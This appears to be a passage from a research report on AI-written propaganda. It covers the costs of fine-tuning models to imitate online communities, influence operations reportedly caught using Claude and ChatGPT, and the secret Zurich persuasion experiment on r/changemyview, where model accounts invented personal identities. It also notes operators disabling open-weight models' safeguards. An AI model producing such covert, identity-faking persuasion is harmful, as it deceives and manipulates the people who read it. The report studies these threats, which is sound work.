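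| | Human writers | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts needed | 10,000 | 20,000 | 13,333 |
| Writing or review | $5,000 | $1,670 | $1,110 |
| Fine-tuning | $0 | $0 | $36 |
| Accounts | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Total | $5,500 | $2,170 | $1,646 |

The table leaves out the cost of generating the drafts, which would be under $10 at GPT-4.1 prices. Replacing writers with a prompted model saves about $3,330. Fine-tuning the model saves another $560 on review, or $524 after computing costs.

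That second saving, $524, could easily disappear. If a better prompt also makes three quarters of the drafts usable, the prompted model costs $1,610 in total, and fine-tuning would only add $36 to that cost. An engineer who charges $50 an hour would also use up the saving in ten and a half hours of collecting posts and training the model.

The saving also disappears if nobody reviews the drafts, because there is no review time to save. Either model then costs little more than the $500 for accounts. Running an operation without review is realistic. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system that wrote and published posts on every platform they tested with no human involvement after the initial setup. The notes left in DC Weekly's articles suggest that its operators did not read everything they published.

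For a million posts to the same community, the saving on review would grow to about $56,000, while the computing for training would still cost $36. If the operator divided those posts among 100 communities, it would need 100 models and 100 sets of training data.

### The extra saving from a community's voice

Estimates and field evidence suggest that language models in general make propaganda cheaper to produce. No published study measures how much more an operator saves by adapting a model to a community, mainly because nobody has compared the share of usable output from adapted models with the share from prompted ones.

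Chu and colleagues came closest, but their annotator only chose the better tweet in each pair, and an operator might have been happy to post both or neither. However well a draft imitates the forum's slang, it also has to make the operator's point to be usable, and the trade-off that Pagan and colleagues found between style and meaning could make this harder.

Prompted models may already write convincingly enough that there is little left to improve. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models for false news articles, social media profiles, posts and replies about British politics. Most models complied without any special prompting. In experiments with 2,340 participants, people failed more than half the time to recognize text as AI-written for almost all the models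 released since 2022. Passing as human is easier than passing as a member of a particular forum, but it may be enough for many operators.

Musser cites an earlier experiment in which 16 of 18 propaganda articles by GPT-3 stuck to the intended claim. By that lenient standard, 89% of the output was usable. Replacing a model that reaches that share with a perfect one would save only about $100 on the 10,000 posts in the example.

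Adapting a model costs so little that a small benefit could justify it. Generating the training data for *Community-Cross-Instruct* cost about $2 for its political communities and $5 for its diet communities. Skill and effort may be bigger obstacles than price. Musser suspected that propagandists would often choose the most convenient tool even when fine-tuning was cheaper.

Avoiding exposure might save an operator the most, but this saving is also the hardest to estimate. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) uses leaked prompts and repeated text as evidence that a model wrote articles for the CopyCop network. Better imitation would not have removed the leaked prompts, though a human reviewer could have. Imitation may even create new clues. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) reports that small models kept a persona's style remarkably stable and says this consistency could help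 investigators.

Exposure hurts an operator more when what it loses takes longer to replace. After the BBC exposed DC Weekly, the same operation quickly set up several similar sites, so the loss seems to have been small. A persona that has spent a year earning a forum's trust would take another year to replace, even if its phone verification cost only ten cents. If closer imitation kept such personas from being exposed, it could be worth far more to the operator than the savings on review.

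## What documented operations have done with language models

As far as public reports show, no operator has tried fine-tuning a model on a target community's own posts. Some would be expected to have tried it if closer imitation could protect a carefully built persona from exposure. The operations that investigators exposed in 2025 and 2026 mostly prompted ready-made models. Operators asked for slanted news, translations and internal paperwork, as well as posts by supposed members of the public. To match an audience's voice, they usually just asked for a particular tone, dialect or reading level.

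Most of the evidence comes from the companies whose models the operators used. Anthropic described nine influence operations in its September 2026 report, and OpenAI published at least four reports on the subject between February and October. Both companies usually rate an operation's spread on the six-category Breakout Scale.

### Influence for sale

LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, ran about 70 fake news sites for readers on six continents. According to Anthropic, the agency used Claude to write original articles and rewrite real ones, and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It slanted the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, and added political content to stories that had none. Each site had its own X account and credited articles to invented journalists, and more than 250 other fake accounts promoted the network.

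The agency seems to have supported whichever side was paying. Its 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo usually backed the Congolese government. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in that country's conflict with Rwanda, but could not identify them. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other, adjusting the tone for different regions.

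Most of the articles drew little visible response, and Anthropic put the operation in Category Two. Anthropic banned the agency before the sites had built an audience, so their poor results don't show how they would have done after a few years. The agency tailored its articles to countries and political camps, which are much broader groups than an online community.

An Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold a platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia. Claude mainly did programming. It helped build the controls for about a thousand fake X accounts, and a system that used census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. Claude also rewrote real reporting for a fake news outlet, Malaysia Pulse, and produced dossiers of false allegations against an opposition politician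 and civil-society groups.

Anthropic rated this operation Category Two as well, because it found no sign that real communities had picked up the material. The platform's own dashboard recorded millions of views or likes for a senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures. One request was for a million artificial views of the prime minister's account, and an operator can sell such views without writing anything.

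In 2025, Anthropic exposed a commercial service that ran political personas for clients. Firms like this probably have little reason to fine-tune a model for one community, because the next client may want a different audience or the opposite opinion, and a new prompt is enough to make the change.

### Posing as ordinary people

One operation in Kenya was closer to ordinary astroturfing. The operator chose the topic, arguments and hashtags, then had Claude turn them into batches of exactly 50 tweets that looked spontaneous. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator used the same template to advertise shops, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic rated the campaign Category One and concluded it had not reached any real people.

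In Bangladesh, one person wrote a program that repeatedly prompted Claude to write 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image descriptions in Bengali. The material was used in Facebook, YouTube and TikTok livestreams aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. The operator wanted stories that were "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers to understand. The program produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, but Anthropic found no evidence that they spread beyond the channels that carried them.

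This operation tried to address villagers without posing as one of them. A newsreader can use short words and frightening stories without sounding like a neighbour, and viewers only had to believe they were watching news.

Chinese operators have posed as invented members of the public. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, the first probably run by people working for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans of various backgrounds, these operators complained on X that data centres were raising electricity bills. They also posed as immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors of Chinese origin living in the United States. In these roles they had ChatGPT write messages to a YouTuber, hoping to get a former Chinese police officer to criticise America.

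The second campaign attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators requested short comments in bulk, often in a colloquial tone, and one called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood platforms with comments. OpenAI rated this campaign Category One and found no evidence that either campaign had spread beyond its own accounts. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the subject, since one campaign criticised data centres and the other had links to accounts spreading false claims about ChatGPT. But exaggerating the threat would have served that interest better than reporting that both campaigns had failed.

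Sometimes the operators imitated a community's language well but posted about subjects its members were unlikely to raise. In 2025 OpenAI exposed Storm-2035, an Iranian operation whose accounts posed as Latinos. One account tweeted that Iran's military power had forced the United States to negotiate on Iranian terms. The Internet Research Agency had tried to prevent this kind of mistake a decade earlier by telling staff posing as Americans not to promote Russia. Typical Storm-2035 tweets got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

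OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of operators in several countries that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. The operators used ChatGPT to write comments in Argentinian Spanish. Some criticised the Argentinian edition of Rolling Stone for its coverage of Rudnev, and the operators posted these under the magazine's Instagram posts about music. Another user replied "eh????" to one of them.

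A community-aligned model might not have written the Storm-2035 tweet, because Latino users' posts would rarely praise Iranian missiles. But the operators wanted to praise Iran, so a model that avoided the subject would have been less useful to them. The Argentinian comments have the same problem, because hardly anyone commenting on a post about a musician wants to discuss Rudnev.

### Copying one person's style

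The operation in these reports that came closest to deliberate voice imitation imitated a single person. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators copied an activist's Telegram account and had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his writing style. They then told Claude in Persian that it was now the activist, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an impostor.

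The operation also used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran, and sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. It published videos of AI-generated speakers who looked like average Iranians. It initially kept the organisation's name off its social media pages so that they would seem neutral.

Anthropic rated the whole operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale because most of its material stayed on the group's own media outlets and supporting accounts. The scale doesn't measure what happens in private chats, where a contact who trusts the activist may reveal something dangerous.

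The method also differed from community-style alignment. The agent imitated one man with a large archive of posts, under a name his contacts already trusted. Strangers in a forum would have trusted it much less. Anthropic says the model read the posts, which amounts to adding examples to a prompt, and mentions no further training.

A Russian operation in the Central African Republic may also have copied writing styles. According to a picture caption in Anthropic's report, it exported Telegram channels for "stylistic voice analysis, cloning and distribution". The channels were pro-Russian and associated with the operation, so the operators were apparently copying writers on their own side.

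### Borrowing the authority of experts and news outlets

Several operators tried harder to seem authoritative than ordinary. One operator, probably in Russia, used ChatGPT to write articles about African politics under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under this name and no credible evidence that he existed. The operator asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and sometimes pasted in a manager's feedback in Russian. The operation's most successful Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers, but African news sites published the articles.

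The false research institute that the Council on Foreign Relations described was called the International Burke Institute. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), ChatGPT wrote posts promoting the institute and replies to real users of the newsletter platform Substack, but not the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 of these articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name.

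Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author, who had not known that the site was using her name, and found that two listed experts had died before the institute was founded. The institute says it is a legitimate think tank.

The operators told ChatGPT to hide any signs that they were Russian, but they were less careful elsewhere. A Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", and an article on the institute's site called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition", after a Slavic word for traffic light. OpenAI does not attribute either phrase to its model, and thinks the second came from machine translation. A plain prompt would probably have fixed both, so these mistakes are better evidence of the operators' carelessness than of the limits of prompting.

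Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and help write the pitches. They also used it to produce batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

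The same people, using the same model, succeeded in placing articles but failed with comments. This comparison is useful but imperfect, since the articles took more work and an outlet's followers may not have read them.

A Russian operation in Latin America spread furthest. It set up the Social Research Center, supposedly a platform for studying the Indian diaspora there. Local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, did much of its research, so its authentic local voice came from real people. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level.

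The operators used ChatGPT mostly for office work, but also to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reports that some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI saw possible links between the operators and Politology, reportedly a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who had funded the Internet Research Agency.

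Anthropic linked the operation in the Central African Republic to Politology as well. A Russian speaker there used Claude to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that Russia's Wagner Group created in 2017. The scripts looked like the work of local journalists. Claude also drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operation already had an FM station to broadcast its message daily, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Four.

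People working for Russian state media used four other accounts. One contractor used Claude to write Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's Spanish service and for a Telegram channel that passed off Russian views as local commentary. Anthropic matched some of Claude's text to published material, ranging from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to a script that went on air. It did not assign these accounts a Breakout category.

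Staff at three Iranian state institutions used Claude to make their institutions' messages seem independent. They used it to turn government bulletins into material in six languages, attribute claims to foreign writers and plan hashtags that would seem to come from ordinary citizens. One staff member described his role as "not to be the narrator, but the director". A command room in Mashhad had dozens of activists repackage the security services' reports under personas with no visible link to the services, and paid to promote the results on more than 100 Iranian channels. Anthropic put the operation in Category Three after seeing channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards share the content.

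In the last of Anthropic's nine cases, an operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates ran about 300 fake influencer accounts. The operator also used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, so that they would sound like independent witnesses to the war in Sudan. In its list of trends, Anthropic refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but it contradicts this in its account of the case, where it says it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

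### How far the operations spread

The Record noted in 2024 that no operation in an OpenAI report of that year had scored above Category Two. Several operations have since received higher ratings. The table lists the developers' ratings for operations from 2025 and 2026, from lowest to highest.

| Operation | Who the material seemed to come from | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian operation Storm-2035 | Latinos | One |
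| Kenyan tweets | Ordinary Kenyans | One |
| Chinese campaign on tariffs | Ordinary X users | One |
| French agency's news sites | Local newsrooms | Two |
| Malaysian platform | X users and a local news outlet | Two |
| People's Mojahedin network | An activist, average Iranians and neutral pages | Two |
| Bangladeshi livestreams | News programmes | Three |
| Iranian institutions | Foreign writers, independent media and citizens | Three |
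| Emirati operation | Influencers and a human-rights group | Three |
| International Burke Institute | A think tank and ordinary users | Low Three |
| Rybar content farm (Russia) | Rybar itself and apparently unconnected accounts | High Three |
| Campaign for Rudnev | Argentinian news pages and commenters | Low Four |
| Manuel Godsin articles | An academic | Low Four |
| Central African radio | Local journalists | Four |
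| Social Research Center | Researchers and leaked documents | Five |

The operations that relied entirely on posing as ordinary people all stayed in Category One. Those that reached Category Four or Five placed material in established media or made claims that officials felt they had to deny. The campaign for Rudnev used both methods, and its high rating comes from articles on regional news sites. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions.

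This pattern is partly a result of the scale, because any story that mainstream media repeat goes into Category Four. The ratings also aren't entirely consistent. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi livestreams in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although it found no wider audience. The Malaysian operation also used several platforms without reaching real communities, but Anthropic put it in Category Two.

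Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, provides better evidence about how much wording matters. OpenAI banned users who generated posts for Rybar and for accounts with no declared connection to it. One user generated seven English tweets with a single prompt, and six X accounts posted one each. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 from an account with 827.

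The same model and prompt produced all six tweets, but their results differed by a factor of more than 2,600. This was a single small batch, and the tweets were not identical. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers mattered more than whether AI had written the text. Better imitation might help an account win followers, but none of these cases shows that happening.

Even a large staff may not get an influence operation much engagement. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose ChatGPT account OpenAI banned, recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments. The operators reported these figures themselves, but they had little reason to understate their success to their superiors.

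High view counts can also overstate an operation's influence. In 2025 OpenAI reported that the YouTube channel of an operation called Stop News, which used an AI newsreader, averaged about 5,100 views per video. But OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos or that news media had cited them.

### Models that operators run themselves

Developers cannot monitor how people use open-weight models, so evidence about their use comes from officials, leaked documents and the operators' own statements. The most ambitious examples appeared in September 2026. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that groups in Iran, China and Israel ran agents on Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts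 about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages.

American officials, speaking anonymously, described these campaigns as among the first in which agents running on Chinese models had handled every stage. In most cases, the operators had turned off the models' safeguards. Frenkel and colleagues described the campaigns as crude.

The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports that the investigation traced some of the activity to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. IntelEye used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run about 1,000 fake accounts before an Israeli election, and the accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, denied that it runs influence campaigns and called the work defensive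 research. He also said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments had not been very successful.

As in the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues warned about, software ran many accounts in these campaigns with little human help. But public reports do not show agents testing messages and learning from the reactions, or spending months inside one community. Posting on both sides of an argument could be meant to inflame it, but it is also a sensible way to test software, so it does not settle the dispute over IntelEye's motives.

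Chinese police units may also run their own models. The person who kept the record of 50,000 posts claimed that teams in one province had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The same person had asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

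OpenAI found memes from the campaign under a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". In November, accounts posted the same memes under a more idiomatic version of the phrase, which suggests that the operators had noticed the slightly unnatural wording and corrected it. The correction did not attract an audience. On one YouTube channel that used both versions, none of the videos OpenAI checked had more than four views.

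Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy, made public through Vanderbilt University, describe tailoring messages to individual users, which would be more precise than imitating a whole community. There is no compelling evidence that GoLaxy ran such a campaign, so the documents mainly show what the company wanted to build or sell.

The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future has tracked CopyCop, a Russia-linked news network that has run its own language models. Prompts leaked in the network's articles suggest that its operators simply gave the model ordinary instructions, even when they were free to retrain it.

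### The missing example of community fine-tuning

None of these sources shows an influence operation fine-tuning a model on a target community's posts. The nearest public example is the model trained on 4chan posts, but the researcher who built it was not running an influence operation.

One of Anthropic's surveillance cases includes a possible sign of model training. The operator was S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company, or someone acting for it. The operator used Claude to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf into six groups (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural) and to write posts in four languages for personas meant to pass as supporters or opponents of the Iranian government. Anthropic mentions a "synthetic training corpus" containing invented account names for the groups.

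The corpus was apparently meant for the software that sorts users, and its accounts were invented. A model trained on invented posts would learn another model's imitation of a young Iranian or a cleric, including any stereotypes. Anthropic banned the operator's account at the pilot stage and does not believe that the operator had used the invented accounts.

Operators have altered open-weight models. The agents in the New York Times investigation ran with their safeguards turned off, which makes a model more likely to comply with requests but doesn't give it a community's voice. An operator with the skill to modify a model could probably also fine-tune it on forum posts, so lack of ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

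A simpler explanation is that most of these operators had no use for it. They wanted to supply radio scripts, rewrite news for dozens of countries or flood a platform with comments. Prompting would also be more convenient and would suit operators whose clients changed. The People's Mojahedin case shows that even an operator who wanted to copy one person's exact style could give a model that person's posts without training it.

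Some cases may remain undiscovered, because developers cannot see who retrains an open-weight model, and the posts it writes would not ordinarily reveal how the operator trained it. The lack of known examples is therefore good evidence about operators caught using hosted models, but much weaker evidence about everyone else.

### What the public record misses

Developers that host their own models can see what an operator asks for, but they cannot directly see how the output is used. Anthropic, for example, has to search public sources for posts that match material produced with Claude. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead after OpenAI's model refused to help, and OpenAI learned this only because the user returned for help with a report. If the user had written that report with another model, OpenAI might have had only a record of the refusal.

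Developers can also miss activity that passes through their own services. OpenAI acknowledges in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that a meaningful share of threat activity, such as translating text or creating a website, could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Community-style alignment raises the same problem, since a request to rewrite a paragraph in the voice of a parent on a school forum might come from an operator, a novelist or a parent.

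Careless operators are easier to catch. The Iranian officials who used Claude repeatedly named their institutions and roles in their conversations. Anthropic found the radio operation after a Wagner research group pointed to it, and found the Kenyan tweets through a tip from OpenAI. Operators who don't appear in the reports might also be better at imitation.

The low ratings also partly reflect early bans, because developers stop some operations before anyone can tell whether their accounts would have won trust. Anthropic says that it disrupted several operations before they could build an audience. Imitating a community may take months of posting, so early bans make it especially hard to judge whether this tactic works.

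Operators tend to exaggerate their own work. BBS advertised its Malaysian platform as "military-grade". Rybar's representatives drew up plans for covert campaigns in Africa that would cost up to $600,000 a year, but OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched them. Staff also have reason to exaggerate when they report to a superior, and much of what OpenAI knows about the Social Research Center comes from such reports. Once journalists expose an operation, its owners have reason to play it down, so IntelEye's description of its agents as unsuccessful is hard to judge.

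Investigators can sometimes match generated text to real posts and count the responses, as OpenAI did with Rybar's tweets. This works best for public posts on large platforms. Investigators would probably miss an operator who ran a model on their own computer and spent a year posting as a persona in a small private forum, unless other members became suspicious and told someone.

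## Whether messages in a community's voice change opinions

Most operations that developers have exposed reached too few people for anyone to learn whether their posts could change minds. Experiments can test this more directly, because researchers can make sure people read the message. But a message can work in three ways, and few experiments separate them.

A message may change a reader's opinion because it contains a better argument, with facts or reasons the reader had not considered. It may also seem to come from a member of the reader's own group, so the reader trusts it more. Or it may be one of many messages that agree, which makes a view look common.

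Imitating a community's voice should have the least effect on how persuasive the argument itself is, since the case for a new water law rests on the same facts whether it is put in a farmer's words or an economist's. It should have more effect on how readers see the writer, because on an anonymous forum the writing is often the main clue to who someone is. It should also affect how many people seem to agree, since one operator's posts look independent only if they seem to come from different members.

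### The experiment on r/changemyview

The closest thing to a direct test took place on r/changemyview, a subreddit with almost four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted model-written replies on the forum. They have remained anonymous, and describe the experiment in a short abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They assigned each post at random to one of three conditions:

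- Generic: the models saw only the post's title and text.
- Personalised: the models also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's earlier activity.
- Community-aligned: the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas in the past. They wanted it to match the forum's writing style and unwritten norms.

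In every condition, the system generated 16 candidate replies and a model chose one through a knockout tournament. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts, then discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478.

| Condition | Replies that earned a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2–3% |

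The community-aligned model did better than the average member but only about half as well as the generic condition. According to the researchers, no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments. But a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment.

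The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university, and on 26 April they informed the members in a post, available as the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators wrote that they would have refused permission if asked. The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The moderators also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their approved plan to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting the ethics commission again.

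The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but at first it defended publication, calling the risks minimal and the insights important. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish the paper and stopped using the data.

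### Why the Zurich figures are hard to interpret

The community-aligned condition may have been less persuasive because of the models it used rather than the community's voice. It used only GPT-4o, while the other two conditions also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. If either of those was more persuasive than GPT-4o, the generic condition could have done better even if voice had no effect.

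The counts are also small. If the three groups were about the same size, the community-aligned model earned about 14 deltas from 159 posts and the generic condition about 27. The gap is about 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7. This is reasonable evidence that fine-tuning did not make the replies much more persuasive, but weak evidence that it made them less persuasive.

The conditions also didn't cleanly separate the effect of an argument from the effect of who seemed to be making it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of the experiment's comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. In 43% of them, the account claimed a personal identity or experience, such as being a veteran or a lawyer. The archive doesn't show which condition each comment came from, so the generic replies may have relied on invented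 identities as much as the community-aligned ones did.

The comments also differed from members' usual writing. About 75% cited outside sources and 93% contained disagreement or correction. Earlier studies of the forum found that most human counter-arguments contained no claim to authority, and that members agreed with the poster about as often as they disagreed. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare comments from the same threads, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the accounts could win deltas without arguing the way members typically do.

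Munger's *do not worry about ethical implications* raises another problem with the comparison with human members. It argues that discarding deleted posts could explain the models' whole advantage, because people may have been less likely to delete posts when a reply had persuaded them. This is a serious objection, since the researchers discarded 55% of the posts. But even if none of the discarded posts had led to a delta, the models' overall success rate would have been about 7%, still well above the human members' 2.7%. The totals in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* give a similar rate of just under 8% (137 deltas from 1,783 comments).

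Munger also notes that the experiment did not control for truth or effort. A made-up personal story can fit an argument better than a member's real experiences, and few members would write as much as a model does. The models' advantage could therefore come from using invented stories and writing more. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that some of the posters may have been AI accounts.

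A delta does not always mean a changed mind either. Freeborn, Alikani and Sicilia (2026) note in *Change My View?* that posters award deltas for complete reversals, modified views and mere concessions. In an exchange that the Zurich researchers use to illustrate the forum, the poster gives a commenter one delta for raising factors the poster had "previously ignored". The posters had also asked strangers to argue with them, unlike the targets of influence operations.

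### The route through better arguments

Much larger experiments have measured what makes a model's arguments persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how many points different changes added to the models' persuasive effect.

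| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply from at least 12 candidates, using a model trained to predict persuasion (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computing | 1.6 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |
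| Fine-tuning on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The last row is relevant to the Zurich result because researchers in both experiments fine-tuned a model on examples that had persuaded people before, and neither found a measurable improvement. Choosing among several candidate responses did make the British study's open-weight models more persuasive, and the Zurich system used this kind of selection in all three conditions.

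The models persuaded best when they made many factual claims, and less well when they used strategies such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. Each extra claim was associated with an additional shift in opinion of about 0.3 points. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

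Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasion, but two teams agree that tailoring messages to the reader adds little. One of them, Argyle and colleagues (2025), found that neither tailored messages nor interactive exchanges were much more persuasive than a single generic message. The tailoring result is relevant to community-style alignment because both methods adapt a message to its audience, although tailoring usually changes the arguments rather than the voice.

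Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the strongest results so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared models with several kinds of human persuader, all of whom had cash incentives. The models beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

The researchers then made a model write at a human pace and length. Its replies fell from 294 words to 55 and took about a minute and a half to arrive, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. With these limits, the model was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Participants rated the restricted model 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one on a 100-point scale, but it changed their opinions by 4.2 points less.

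An operator who wants to pass as a forum member may face the same trade-off. The model's advantage comes mainly from replies packed with statistics, but a persona that answers every casual remark with 300 words of them will look out of place on most forums. This is only an inference, because the experiment took place in private chats. A debate forum like r/changemyview may be an exception, since the Zurich accounts' comments there had a median length of 226 words and nobody seems to have objected to their length.

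### The route through a familiar messenger

Psychologists have found that changing only who gives an answer can greatly change how often people go along with it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues in which participants heard other people give an obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the answer 32% of the time when they had no information about the others' group, 58% when the others belonged to their own group, and 8% when the others belonged to an opposing group.

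This finding is the best reason to think that a community's voice could matter, because the answer contained no argument. But people may repeat a wrong answer to fit in without believing it. The participants also knew which group the others belonged to, while forum members have to infer it from a username, a posting history and the writing. The finding doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if slang were the only clue.

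*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) tests for a similar effect in simulations where one language model tries to persuade another while each plays an invented person. Arguments from one small Llama model worked slightly better when the two characters were nearly identical, such as two Japanese software engineers in their thirties, than when they had nothing in common. No people took part, so the result may only reflect what models have learned about how similar people are supposed to behave.

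Whether a messenger seems human may matter too. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people interacted with both humans and AI agents. Afterwards, they reviewed nine of these exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been human, and rated how willing they were to adopt what the partner had expressed. They resisted contributions they thought came from an AI.

That would give an operator a reason to invest in imitation. However, participants guessed for themselves whether a partner was an AI, and some may have guessed that it was because they disliked what it had written. Experiments that label messages as AI-written avoid this problem, and Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that such labels have not been found to make messages less persuasive. People might still react more strongly to learning that a supposed neighbour is a machine than to seeing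 a label on a message that never claimed to be from a neighbour.

Time spent in a community could also make a messenger more persuasive. The persuaders in the 2026 experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. A long-established persona might benefit from such familiarity, but experiments with a single conversation cannot test this.

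None of these experiments changes only the dialect or slang of a message. A direct test would show a forum's members the same argument twice, once in the forum's idiom and once in plain English, from otherwise similar accounts. If members found the two equally convincing, a community-aligned model's imitation of their voice would do little beyond helping accounts avoid suspicion.

### The route through apparent agreement

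People follow a majority for two main reasons. They may think the others know something, which psychologists call informational influence, or they may want to avoid standing out, which is normative influence. An operator could exploit either, but the results differ. Someone who takes the apparent majority view as evidence that a vaccine is dangerous may refuse it in private, while someone who only fears an argument may keep quiet and get vaccinated.

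Evidence on whether people conform to groups of machines is mixed. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which robots gave wrong answers together. One found no significant conformity among people, another found that people did conform, and a third found that children conformed while adults tended to resist.

Language models may have more influence than those robots because people expect them to be knowledgeable. In an experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who received advice from several AI advisers shifted towards the majority. They relied on the majority most when estimating income, where they were more likely to consider the AI knowledgeable, which suggests informational influence. In some tasks, people who reported feeling more social pressure also relied on the majority more. Part of the shift was probably sensible, because the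 majority of several advisers is often a better guide than one.

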